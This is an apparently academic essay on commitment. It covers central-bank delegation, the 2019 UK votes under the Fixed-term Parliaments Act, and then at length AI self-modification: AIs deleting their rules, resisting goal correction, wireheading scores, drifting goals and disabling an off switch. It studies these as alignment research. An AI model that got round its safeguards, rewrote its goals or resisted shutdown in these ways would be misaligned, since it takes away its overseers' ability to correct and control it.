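The government could instead pay to find out whether an emergency is real. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a principal who must instruct an agent who is better informed but biased towards higher actions. If checking the facts is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may do anything below the limit, or ask for a check and then take whatever action the facts justify. For a central bank that leans towards inflation, this would mean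 a ceiling it could exceed only after outsiders had confirmed the slump. The rule would make honest exceptions easier without making cheating easier, which a single penalty for all overrides can't do.

These designs also help answer an awkward question for anyone who defends delegation against McCallum. If a government can make a bank's mandate hard to rewrite, why doesn't it do the same for the policy itself? It could require zero inflation in its constitution and do without the bank.

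Perino offers an argument in the bank's defense. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project but would rather not pay once the work is done. It can write the promise into law, and repealing the law costs as much as passing it did. If repeal costs 6, the government will pay the firm up to 6 rather than repeal the law. Perino says McCallum is right if the government knows from the start what the project is worth. Handing the payment decision to an official then makes no difference, because the official's mandate has to rest on the same kind of law.

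But suppose the project may be worth 20 or only 2, and nobody can write a law that covers every possibility. Under a fixed promise, the government pays 6 for either. An official can pay 6 for the good project and very little for the poor one, and a firm that knows which it has will put little effort into a poor one. Since the government no longer risks overpaying for poor projects, it is willing to pass a costlier law that supports larger payments for good ones. Perino proves that the government always chooses a higher level of commitment when it delegates, if the official responds at least somewhat to new information.

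In Perino's model, the commitment still comes entirely from the cost of repeal, and delegation only makes the government more willing to pay for that commitment. He also assumes that the official isn't tempted to withhold payment once the work is finished, so his result applies to a central bank only if its governor has no similar temptation.

### Changing one's mind for a fee

In most models of commitment, one player moves first and can't take the move back. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, drop this assumption. Two players announce what they will do on a fixed future date. They may change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs money, and the fee rises as the date approaches until it exceeds anything they could gain by changing. The players therefore become bound only as the date approaches, and Caruana and Einav study who becomes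 bound to what along the way.

In their example, one firm has a market to itself and a rival is considering entering it. The first number in each cell is the existing firm's payoff.

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Existing firm doesn't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The rival would enter if it could make an irreversible first move, and the existing firm would accept the entry. If the existing firm could make such a move first, it would prepare to fight, and the rival would stay out. In Caruana and Einav's version, the two firms take turns from time 0 to time 20, and changing an announcement at time *t* costs *t*.

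They work backwards from the end. A rival that faces a fight saves 10 by withdrawing, so it will withdraw at any time before time 10. The existing firm knows this, so if the rival has announced that it will enter, the firm can switch to fighting just before time 5, pay a fee of almost 5, drive the rival out and get 10 instead of 5. The rival foresees this and never announces entry. So the existing firm doesn't fight, the rival stays out, and neither ever changes its announcement or pays a fee. The existing firm gets 12, more than it would have got by committing to fight at the beginning.

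The incumbent firm does so well partly because it can still change its mind. If it had bound itself at the start not to fight, the rival would have entered. Its threat works because switching to a fight costs little early on, while backing out soon costs too much. Caruana and Einav call this a "commitment ladder", where players bind themselves to particular actions one step at a time. They also prove that with two players the outcome doesn't depend on who moves first, as long as both can revise often enough, though with three or more it sometimes does.

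A player may even gain from a position that it intends to abandon. In another of their examples, one of the first player's two actions is always better for it, but if it starts with that action, the second player's response leaves it with a payoff of only 1. So it starts with the worse action and keeps to it until the second player would lose more than it gained by changing its own action. The first player then switches and gets 13, minus 7 for switching, for a total of 6. The second player foresees the switch from the start but can't do better by resisting.

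Wage setters are in a stronger position than that second player, because if they see a government's switch coming, they can ask for higher wages first. In the inflation model, commitment therefore depends on whether changing the bank's mandate after wages are set would carry a penalty of at least 1 for the government, not on how often the government changes it beforehand. A mandate that is easy to change in spring and hard to change in autumn will commit the government if unions bargain in autumn, but much less if they bargain in spring.

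This leaves open McCallum's question of who controls the fee. Caruana and Einav suggest that if players can choose how costly it is to change their minds, one can treat that choice as another move in the game, with its own cost of switching between a high fee and a low one. The game can then include a government that raises or lowers the obstacles to rewriting its bank's mandate. But removing an obstacle must also be costly, or the government will remove it as soon as wages are set and then change the mandate at no cost.

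## A parliament that legislates against its later majorities

A government usually needs the legislature to pass a law before it can rewrite its central bank's mandate, but a legislature can escape one of its own laws by passing another. This is why Hobbes thought that a sovereign is never subject to the law. In 2011 the UK Parliament passed an Act that made it harder for later MPs to call an early election. Eight years later, MPs who wanted an election bypassed the Act with a short Bill that went through the House of Commons in a day.

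### Two thirds of all seats

Before 2011, a British prime minister could ask the monarch to dissolve Parliament at a time that suited the governing party. When the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats formed a coalition in 2010, they agreed to fix the length of a Parliament at five years. The House of Commons Library explains that this gave the coalition some stability, because everyone could expect the Parliament to run its full term. The Liberal Democrats, as the smaller party, had an interest in a fixed term because a prime minister who expected to win alone could otherwise have dropped them and called an election.

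The *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* left two ways to hold an election early. First, the Commons could pass the motion "That there shall be an early parliamentary general election". If MPs voted on it, the motion needed votes equal to at least two thirds of all seats in the House, including vacant ones. With 650 seats, that meant 434 votes, and not voting had the same effect as voting against. Second, an ordinary majority could pass a motion of no confidence in the government. An election then followed unless the House passed a motion of confidence within 14 days. This route was awkward for a prime minister who wanted an election, because his own MPs would have to vote against him and the opposition would have two weeks to try to form a government.

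The two-thirds rule applied only to the motion. Parliament could still amend or repeal the Act itself by an ordinary majority.

### The votes of 2017 and 2019

In April 2017 Theresa May asked for an election almost three years before the next one was due, and MPs agreed by 522 votes to 13. Opposition parties find it hard to vote against an early election, because that would suggest to voters that they don't want the chance to replace the government. The Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* says the episode showed that snap elections were still a feature of British politics.

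In September 2019 Boris Johnson wanted an election on 15 October. The opposition had a reason to refuse, because the United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, possibly without a deal. On 4 September the Commons voted 298 to 56 in favour of an election (UK Parliament, *MPs vote against motion for an early general election*, 2019), but the motion failed because it was 136 votes short of the number required. According to The Independent, three Labour MPs voted for it and 28 against. Most other Labour MPs abstained, including Valerie Vaz, who explained in *Government defeated twice on holding an early General Election* (2019) that Labour supported an election but not at the cost of leaving without a deal. Johnson tried again on 9 September and failed again.

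By 28 October the EU had agreed to postpone Brexit until the end of January. Johnson proposed an election on 12 December and lost his third motion, with 299 votes for and 70 against. The Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party wanted an election too, but the prime minister recommended the polling day under the 2011 Act, and they didn't trust him with it. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Early Parliamentary General Election* (2019), the Liberal Democrat leader Jo Swinson objected to giving the government "carte blanche" over the date. After the vote, Johnson announced a short Bill that would fix the date in law. LabourList's *Latest election attempt fails* (2019) pointed out that the Bill would need only a simple majority.

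The next day the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, said that a no-deal Brexit was now off the table and that his party would back an election. MPs rejected an amendment to hold it on 9 December by 315 to 295, then passed the Bill by 438 to 20 (UK Parliament's *MPs have voted for a early parliamentary general election* (2019)).

| Date | What MPs voted on | For | Against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
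| 19 April 2017 | Motion under the 2011 Act | 522 | 13 | 434 | Passed |
| 4 September 2019 | Motion under the 2011 Act | 298 | 56 | 434 | Failed |
| 28 October 2019 | Motion under the 2011 Act | 299 | 70 | 434 | Failed |
| 29 October 2019 | Short Bill, final Commons vote | 438 | 20 | More for than against | Passed |

The *Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019* became law on 31 October and set one election for 12 December. It treated that date as if the prime minister had recommended it under the 2011 Act, whose rules on dissolving Parliament then applied as usual. It didn't repeal the 2011 Act, so the two-thirds rule remained in force for the next Parliament.

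In the election campaign, the Conservatives blamed the 2011 Act for paralysis, Labour said it had propped up weak governments, and both promised to repeal it. Parliament did so on 24 March 2022, as the official text of the *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 (repealed)* notes. Repeal alone might not have restored the monarch's old power to dissolve Parliament. The Commons Library reports that experts disagreed about this, so the 2022 Act provided that the old powers applied again as if the 2011 Act had never existed.

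### What the Act prevented and what it delayed

The Act prevented an election on 15 October 2019. Under the old rules Johnson could have asked the Queen for one, and the country would have voted about eight weeks earlier than it did, before it was due to leave the EU.

It is less clear that the two-thirds threshold was what stopped Johnson from calling an election. On the day of the 298–56 vote, MPs also passed a Bill requiring him to seek a delay to Brexit, by 327 to 299 according to TheyWorkForYou's *European Union (Withdrawal) (No. 6) Bill* (2019). If an ordinary majority had been enough to call an election, the MPs who abstained could have voted against it, and Johnson would probably still have lost. The Act stopped him mostly by moving the decision from the prime minister to the Commons. The threshold did make things easier for Labour, which could block an election without voting against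 one. Corbyn had called for an election 35 times in the previous year, by Johnson's count in Hansard (2019).

In October the threshold delayed Johnson by a day. His request on 28 October for an election on 12 December failed, but he got the same date the next day. His opponents gained from the delay because the date was now in a statute and he couldn't move it.

The Bill received 438 votes, four more than the motion would have needed, so the two-thirds rule wouldn't have stopped the same MPs from passing a motion that day. But the possibility of a Bill may have influenced their votes. Once the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish nationalists were ready to support an election, Labour could no longer prevent one by abstaining, so it had less to gain from holding out. Corbyn's stated reason for supporting an election was that the risk of no deal had gone, and both reasons may have mattered.

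The Act made no visible difference to the 2017 election, and governments still had to keep the support of the Commons. *The Status and Effect of Confidence Motions and the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (2018), a House of Commons committee report, describes that principle as still fundamental. The Parliament that passed the Act ran for its full five years, but the coalition parties may have wanted that anyway, just as the woman with the private rule may not have wanted a drink on Wednesday.

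### Why Parliament didn't lock the door

British constitutional lawyers traditionally hold that Parliament can make or repeal any law, so it can't bind its successors. If one Parliament could pass a law that no later one could repeal, the later one would have less power, even though voters had elected it more recently. When two Acts conflict, courts normally apply the newer one, even if it doesn't mention the older. They make an exception for some statutes of constitutional importance, which Parliament can repeal only in express words, though still by an ordinary majority.

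Suppose the 2011 Act had also required the votes of two thirds of MPs to repeal it. On the traditional view, a later Parliament could have repealed that clause by an ordinary majority and then repealed the rest. Some lawyers think instead that Parliament can't limit what later laws say but can change the procedure for making them, so a court could refuse to recognise a repeal that hadn't followed the new procedure. The 2011 Act contained no such clause, so no court had to decide between these views.

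Other countries have constitutions that ordinary legislation can't change. In Canada, the general procedure for amending the constitution requires the agreement of both houses of the federal parliament and the legislatures of at least two thirds of the provinces (seven of the ten), which must together contain at least half the population. Even a government with a large majority in Ottawa therefore needs the consent of others, as does a government that wants to change the treaty protecting the European Central Bank.

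Most amendments to Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, need two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. But Article 79(3) forbids some amendments even if the vote is unanimous, including any that would abolish the division of the country into states or affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers dispute whether the principles protected by Article 79(3) would limit that constitution too.

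One might reasonably want such a clause for human dignity but not for election dates. If Britain had given fixed terms the same protection, the 438 votes of 29 October would have had no effect, although hardly anyone who voted that day opposed an election.

### Elster's second thoughts

Elster once thought that elections might be a form of self-binding. The philosopher Christina Rothwell traces how he came to this idea and then gave it up in *Ulysses Rebound* (2025). In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster argued that a democracy in which citizens vote on everything, or can recall their representatives at any time, will keep changing course. He suggested that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of protecting itself from its own impulsiveness. He also considered holding elections at random intervals, because politicians who know the date tend to do unpopular things early and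 popular things just before the vote. The 2011 Act made the temptation to time policies this way worse in one respect, since everybody knew the date of the next scheduled election five years ahead.

The idea that a constitution is a way of binding oneself was already popular. Friedrich Hayek compared it to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. John Potter Stockton, a nineteenth-century American senator, described constitutions as chains that people put on in their sane moments so that they don't kill themselves in a frenzy.

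In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster called his earlier suggestion a mistake and said no electorate had ever done such a thing. He now thought that constitutions may bind other people rather than the people who make them. A smoker who wants to quit has a part that can make long-term plans and restrain the rest of him, but a society has "neither an ego nor an id", and no group within it has a special claim to speak for the general interest. He also doubted that constitutions can bind at all. A person can hand his decision over to something outside his control, but there is little outside a society that could enforce its commitments. International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund can discourage a country from breaking a commitment, but they can't prevent it.

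The power to amend a constitution makes it harder to bind later majorities, because they may remove the rules meant to stop them from making self-destructive decisions. But a constitution that nobody can change may become, as Elster puts it, a suicide pact.

Both of his doubts apply to the 2011 Act. The coalition made the rule, but it frustrated Johnson most, and he wasn't an MP when it passed. The Commons could also get round it whenever enough MPs wanted to.

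### Waldron on disagreement

Rothwell thinks that Elster changed his mind partly because of objections from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron said that anyone who thought a constitution was like the binding of Ulysses "is an idiot". (Another philosopher, Wil Waluchow, replied with an article subtitled *An Idiot Defends*.)

Waldron objects that the comparison with Ulysses overlooks disagreement. Ulysses knows beforehand that the song will distort his judgment, and he is sure that he doesn't want to drown. Citizens disagree about rights and justice when they adopt a constitution, and they go on disagreeing afterwards. A later majority that wants to change the rules may be thinking clearly and hold a view that many sensible people already held when the rules were made. If the constitution stops this majority, the side that won the earlier argument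 has beaten the side that would win now, and it is misleading to call that self-control.

In the Brexit debates, Johnson's supporters thought that MPs were defying a referendum, and his opponents thought that he might drag the country into a disaster. Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. With a psychiatric directive, professionals can at least assess whether the patient has lost capacity, but nobody could have made a similar assessment of the House of Commons to determine whose judgment was impaired.

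However, Waldron's objection seems weaker against fixed terms than against a bill of rights. A prime minister who can choose the date of an election will be tempted to pick one that suits his party. Politicians of every party can see this temptation in their opponents, so they could agree to restrain it even if they disagreed about everything else.

Waldron also questions whether a constraint that depends on somebody else's judgment is still precommitment. If a drinker gives a friend his car keys, the friend's decision not to return them keeps him from driving home, and the drinker doesn't control that decision. Rothwell replies that this is the reason for giving the keys away. She is right about the drinker, who asked his friend to keep them. It is harder to say who asked the MPs of 2019 to play the friend's role.

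Defenders have two main answers to the charge that constitutions bind the living to the wishes of the dead. Some argue that constitutional rules make democracy possible. Stephen Holmes compares them to rules of grammar, which allow people to speak rather than restricting what they say. This is a fair defence of having some rule about when elections happen, since there has to be one, but Britain held democratic elections before 2011 without requiring two thirds of MPs to agree to an early one. Others argue that a people is a single body that lasts through time, so today's citizens are bound by what that people chose long ago. Ronald Dworkin compares a citizen to a member of a team, who shares in its defeats even if he played no part in them. Rothwell finds both arguments unconvincing because she thinks the appeal to grammar assumes a view of democracy that critics like Waldron reject, and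 that a people which makes choices across centuries is a strange kind of agent.

### Commitments that nobody chose

Rothwell argues that both sides have misunderstood commitment. She names Elster's two doubts. The "binding-others problem" is that the people a constitution limits are usually not the people who chose it. The "non-bindingness problem" is that a constitution may not limit anyone, either because a document can't enforce itself (James Madison's worry about "parchment barriers") or because people can amend it to bring back whatever it ruled out.

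Rothwell traces the binding-others problem to the assumption that a real commitment must be self-imposed, which she rejects. She thinks people have many commitments they never chose, which come from the way the world is or from social practices they belong to. They can choose whether to fulfil, break or undo these commitments. So a constitution can commit a generation that had no say in it. She accepts that this is undemocratic and thinks constitutions are meant to be.

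The vote of 4 September supports her. Johnson hadn't chosen the two-thirds rule. The Conservative MP William Cash had voted against it, and in Hansard he says it "has always been wrong". Yet when Johnson's side won by 242 votes but fell short of two thirds, Johnson didn't claim that Parliament had agreed to an election. He came back five days later with another motion under the same rule. A constraint that others had imposed limited what he could do when he wanted to do otherwise, which is all a commitment requires in the sense used here. That doesn't answer Waldron, who can agree that the rule bound Johnson and still ask what right the MPs of 2011 had to bind him. Rothwell treats that as a separate question about good government, which seems sensible.

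She replies to the non-bindingness problem that critics take the ropes too literally. A constitution changes what people's actions amount to without tying their hands, because acting unconstitutionally is a serious matter that citizens and other countries will notice. She supports this with Elster's own example of the smoker whose friends will be sarcastic if he lapses.

This explains why nobody tried to treat 299 votes to 70 as enough. It doesn't explain what happened the next day, because the short Act broke no rule. In Rothwell's terms, MPs undid the commitment for one occasion, by a procedure everybody accepted, and suffered none of the disgrace of acting unconstitutionally. The Labour MP Paul Farrelly opposed the Bill and urged colleagues to do the same because an election might still lead to no deal, not because the Bill evaded the threshold. If a rule's force comes from the seriousness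 of breaking it, the rule does little to restrain people who can lawfully set it aside. In 2019, doing so took three days and required a majority in the Commons and the agreement of the House of Lords.

A lawful change can still hurt a government politically if enough people would resent it, as Posen's bankers and savers might resent an attack on the central bank. Fixed terms had no comparable defenders by the end of 2019. The two largest parties both campaigned against them, so neither had to fear that the other would attack it for repealing them.

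## A machine that can rewrite its own rules

When MPs got round the two-thirds rule in 2019, they changed what the law allowed, but not what they wanted. A program that can edit its own code may be able to change both. It could delete a rule that stops it from doing something, or rewrite the goals that make it want to do that thing. But there is a well-known argument that it would usually leave its goals alone, even with full power to change them.

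### Why a machine would keep its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its goals from modification. Such a system judges every action, including changing its goals, by how well the action serves its present goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning at chess. If someone tried to make it care about checkers too, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. The changed robot might be very happy playing checkers, but that happiness has no value under the robot's present goals.

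He is much less hopeful about rules that a machine's goals don't support. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, he considers forbidding a machine to edit its code, or giving it a kind of revulsion at the idea. He thinks the machine will treat either obstacle as a problem to solve if editing would serve its goals. It might build a second machine to run the computations it can't run itself, or add a new layer of software on top of its code and edit that instead.

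### Deleting a rule

Suppose a machine can take a permitted action worth 6 to it, or a forbidden action, A, worth 10. A rule in its code blocks A, and deleting the rule takes time and effort that the machine values at 1. If the rule is separate from the machine's goals, like a filter on a web browser, then obeying it is worth 6, and deleting it and taking A is worth 10 − 1 = 9. So the machine deletes the rule. It would keep the rule if the time and effort were worth more than 4 to it, but they would only deter deletion in the way a bank's fee deters withdrawals.

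Now suppose the machine's goals count doing A as a loss of 20. Deleting the rule and doing A is then worth 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so the machine keeps the rule and obeys it, although it could delete the rule at any time.

| | Obey the rule | Delete the rule and take A |
|---|---|---|
| Rule is separate from the goals | 6 | 9 |
| Goals count A as a loss of 20 | 6 | −11 |

In the second case, the rule no longer affects the machine's choice. If somebody else deleted the rule without penalty to the machine, A would still be worth −10 to the machine, and it would still choose the permitted action.

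The machine could then also edit its goals so that A no longer counted as a loss, which would make A worth 10 to it again. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it values the future.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can edit either their goals or their policy, which is their method of choosing actions. At each step, an agent picks an ordinary action together with the goals or policy it will have at the next step. It values this choice at

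E[u + γV]

where E is the expected value, u is the score its goals give to the current step, V is the value of everything afterwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in the goals they use for scoring and in how they expect to choose after an edit.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have by then. If it deletes the loss, A will be worth 10 to it, so it values the edit at 9 and makes it. Everitt and colleagues prove that the best thing such an agent can do is give every possible outcome the highest score. In their example, an AI system plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its score to 1 whatever happens. After that, it has no reason to play well. At worst, it may care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which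 could make it hard to stop.

An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but it assumes that its edits won't change how it chooses. It expects to take the permitted action even after deleting the loss, so it sees the edit as lowering its score by 1 with no benefit. If the edit didn't lower its score, the agent would be indifferent and might make it by accident. After the edit, it would take A, which is worth −10 by the original goals.

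A realistic agent also scores the future by its present goals, but it knows that its edited self would make the later choices. It foresees that that self would take A, which is a loss of 20 by its present goals, so it does not change them.

| Agent | Goals it judges by | What it expects to do after deleting the loss | Value of deleting the loss | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Edited | Take A | 9 | 6 |
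| Ignorant | Present | Take the permitted action | 5 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Take A | −11 | 6 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its original goals will keep acting in the best way by those goals, whatever edits it makes. It may still edit itself, for example to run faster, but its edits will be harmless by that standard. In Hobbes's terms, the agent can free itself when it will, but it never chooses to. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one best policy makes no edits, but that is also true of ignorant agents, which may make a bad edit when they are indifferent between editing and not editing. The newer proof covers every best policy, so it doesn't matter how a realistic agent breaks ties. The agent's goals also don't have to include a penalty for editing.

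### When changing goals pays

The proof assumes that the agent can make any edit at any time, which makes the result stronger. But it also assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do and that nobody else edits the agent. The proof covers only the agent's goals. A realistic chess player won't change what it counts as winning, but it might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

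Another assumption is that γ stays constant. Strotz showed that plans survive reconsideration in that case. The agent that halves the value of all future rewards doesn't meet this assumption. It plans to wait for the 15 but can foresee that it will take the 10. If it could edit how it weighs rewards, it would gain by making its later self wait, as long as the edit itself lost it less than the 2.5 by which it prefers the 15 at time 0. A realistic agent of this kind would therefore rewrite its own preferences to precommit.

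Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's surroundings don't respond to its edits. This rules out cases in which other people can see the agent's goals. In his talk, Omohundro mentions one such case as an exception to goal protection and credits it to Carl Shulman. A machine in a conflict may gain by changing its goals so that it wants revenge, even when taking it would hurt the machine itself, and showing the other side that it has done so, because the other side will then be afraid to harm it.

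The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure. Suppose a machine is stranded in the desert and the driver can read its code. If it leaves its goals alone, she sees that it won't pay her $1,000 in town, and she drives on. If it edits its goals so that failing to pay counts as a loss of more than $1,000, she rescues it and it ends up with 999,000 by its original goals. So, by those goals, it should make the edit. Once in town, it judges by its new goals and has no reason to change back, though it could do so in a moment. Parfit's traveller, by contrast, needed a change of character that he couldn't easily reverse.

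Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on an AI that changes its goals because of how others will respond. In the story that opens the paper, a machine facing blackmail changes its goals so that giving in would be an enormous loss to it, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. Omohundro describes less strategic cases. A very poor machine might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might agree to change some of its goals to avoid destruction.

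### Committed or merely unchanged

One answer is that the machine that counts A as a loss of 20 isn't committed to avoiding A, because it doesn't prefer A and so has nothing to be held back from. The woman with the private rule is in the same position on a Wednesday when she doesn't feel like a drink. On this view, the machine keeps avoiding A because its preferences haven't changed.

The other answer is that we should compare the machine with the same machine without the loss. That machine would take A, so the loss does make a difference. It doesn't matter that the machine now agrees with the constraint, or that its designers may have put it there.

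Applied generally, the second answer makes almost every preference a commitment. Someone who hates liver, for example, would be committed to not eating it. But the answer seems right about the machine in the desert, which would have kept the money if it hadn't changed its goals to control what it would do in town. So a machine built to like paying its debts could run identical code in town without having bound itself.

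Either machine will pay the driver, so she doesn't need to settle this. She does need to know that the machine's goals will be the same in town as they were in the desert. The proof gives her some assurance that a realistic agent won't deliberately change its goals for the worse, but they can also change by mistake or without anyone deciding to change them.

### Errors and shifting meanings

Omohundro thinks a machine will be very careful about editing itself, because an edit affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm keeps helping, but a small mistake in its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Care may not be enough if it edits itself often. If each edit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its goals, the chance of at least one error in a thousand edits is about 63%. Goal protection makes such an error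 worse, because the machine then judges any further edit by the damaged goals and has no reason to restore the old ones.

One safeguard is to allow only edits that the machine has proved will help. Everitt and colleagues describe one such design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But a proof can rely only on the machine's existing assumptions about itself and the world, which may be wrong.

Omohundro allows another exception for a machine whose goals take up a lot of storage. It may deliberately delete a part of them that it expects never to need, though he thinks this is unlikely to matter. If the machine has never had an opportunity to do A, it might delete the loss of 20 for doing A to save space. It would then have no objection to A if the opportunity came up.

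A constraint can also fail without any edit to its wording, if the agent's understanding of the words changes. Suppose the machine finds a variant of A that it estimates has only a 10% chance of counting as A. The expected loss is 2, so the variant is worth 8, which is more than the permitted option's 6. The machine takes it without needing to delete anything. The constraint works only while the machine estimates at least a 20% chance that its action is forbidden.

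Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an AI system trained on a written constitution might change its internal concepts so that it still follows the principles on familiar tests but no longer applies them to new cases. They don't report a system in which this happened.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by leaving a machine's goals provisional and letting it learn what they want. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces its goals, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because it judges the future by its current goals, however crude. For the same reason, it will resist designers who try to correct its goals. Researchers call this the problem of corrigibility. The warning about learning doesn't apply if the machine's goal from the start is to do whatever the evidence shows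 people want, because learning then serves that goal. However, the machine could still come to misunderstand what counts as evidence.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes between changing a rule, changing the mechanism that revises rules, and changing the criterion that decides which revisions are good. Deleting the block on A changes a rule, and deleting the loss of 20 changes the criterion. Koch calls the problem with changing the criterion the "evaluative lock". If the old criterion approves the new one, the old one still determines the outcome. If some other criterion approves it, that criterion's origin needs explaining. Any guarantee about self-modification therefore depends on something that stays fixed while the agent judges the change.

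Koch's argument is conceptual, with no new experiment. It fits the 2016 proof well, since a realistic agent always uses its present goals to judge a change. Koch also finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system revising its own criterion. When a company retrains a model, for instance, it changes the model from outside, unless the training process counts as part of the system.

### Drift through memory and training

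Goals can also weaken gradually. Suppose each update to the machine reduces the loss it attaches to A by 5%. After 31 updates the loss is still just over 4, and the machine behaves exactly as it did at the start. After the next update the loss is about 3.9, so A is worth 6.1 and the machine takes it, if nothing else blocks A. Anyone who tested its behaviour after each update would have seen nothing wrong until then.

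A realistic agent would object to these updates if it could see where they were leading. But an agent that saves a note about a customer probably doesn't think of this as editing its goals, even if the note affects how it acts later. In that respect it is like the ignorant agent, however carefully it plans everything else. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step for their theory is to drop the assumption that agents know how their actions will modify them.

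Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that this kind of drift is the main danger with AI agents that change over time. The paper divides such an agent into five layers:

- the original training
- the later training that shapes its behaviour
- a written description of itself
- its memory
- any further changes to its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training

People can easily read the self-description and restore an old version. They can also read the memory, but it is harder to tell how much a stored note will influence later decisions. To judge changes to the weights, they mostly have to watch what the agent does. Tallam scores each layer on how hard it is to govern. The score rises the more often a layer changes, the more it affects behaviour, and the harder it is to reverse or observe. The self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and the weights 0.90. Tallam chose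 the numbers behind these scores to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them.

Tallam measured what happens when somebody restores an agent's original self-description. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, started with a description that called for careful answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, and the agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model scored how quick and decisive the agent's style was in its answers to five difficult questions, such as whether to install a security patch when some of the data was missing. The agent scored 2.0 at the beginning, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the original, so 68% of the change remained.

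The experiment is very small, and its result could have a more innocent explanation. The agent remembered that its users wanted quick answers, so it may have been taking their wishes into account, which is much of what a memory is for. Still, anyone who checked only the restored description would have expected the agent to behave as it did at first.

A second test used one small model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, with ten tasks and three runs of each. This time Tallam measured how far the answers had moved from the original ones, without asking a model to judge them. On a measure of meaning, one model's answers after the restoration were on average 78% as far from the originals as they had been with the new description and the memory together. For the other model, the figure was 80%.

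But this is weak evidence that the change persisted. The new description had moved the answers about as far without any memory. The memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers written in advance, so it is hard to see how it could have preserved anything from the new description. The answers may have moved simply because the models had extra text in front of them. Tallam accepts that the test doesn't show that memory carried the change, and plans a larger study to find out.

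Tallam measured a failure to restore behaviour in two small set-ups. The larger claim, that many reasonable updates will add up to behaviour nobody authorized, was argued but not measured. It is plausible because it requires only that some changes affect behaviour more than they affect what people check.

Wang and colleagues worry instead that a system may keep performing well with continued training while becoming harder to correct. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on artificial data, stopping at a set limit in some runs and continuing past it in others. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% with the limit and 91.5% without it. They then gave both versions the same correction and measured how much each improved on new examples. The gain was 0.0050 for the version that stopped at the limit and 0.0044 for the one trained longest, but the reported uncertainty in each figure is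 several times this difference. The classifier also never edited itself, so the claim that self-modifying agents will make themselves harder to correct rests almost entirely on argument.

They propose that an agent should accept an edit only if it passes two checks. The first is that the edit is useful, and the second is that people will still be able to correct the agent afterwards. They acknowledge that if the agent can delete the second check, it is just "another object of optimization". The same calculation applies as for the rule that blocked A. If the agent's goals don't support the check, the agent will delete it whenever the forbidden edit is worth more than the trouble of deleting the check. If the goals do support the check, it is only as stable as they are, even though it was supposed to protect them.

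## Safeguards the agent cannot change

A machine that can delete its own safeguards will keep them only if its goals support them. Designers could instead give someone else the power to lift a safeguard, as Ulysses relied on his crew to untie him. A person might hold a switch that turns the machine off, or a separate program might check what the machine tries to do. But a switch works only if the machine doesn't disable it, which a very capable machine may be able to do.

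### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would choose to leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot wants whatever is best for the person in charge, but it isn't sure what the action it is considering is worth to her. It has three choices. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch. It can turn itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

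Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If it waits and she judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits, although it could disable the switch and thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

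This works because the robot learns something about the action from her decision. If the switch might stop the robot at random, whether or not the action was good, waiting would only add a chance of getting 0 instead of 2.

Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly stops it one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses her. The table shows the cases in between, assuming she allows bad actions at the same rate as she stops good ones.

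| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who is always right | Waiting for a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
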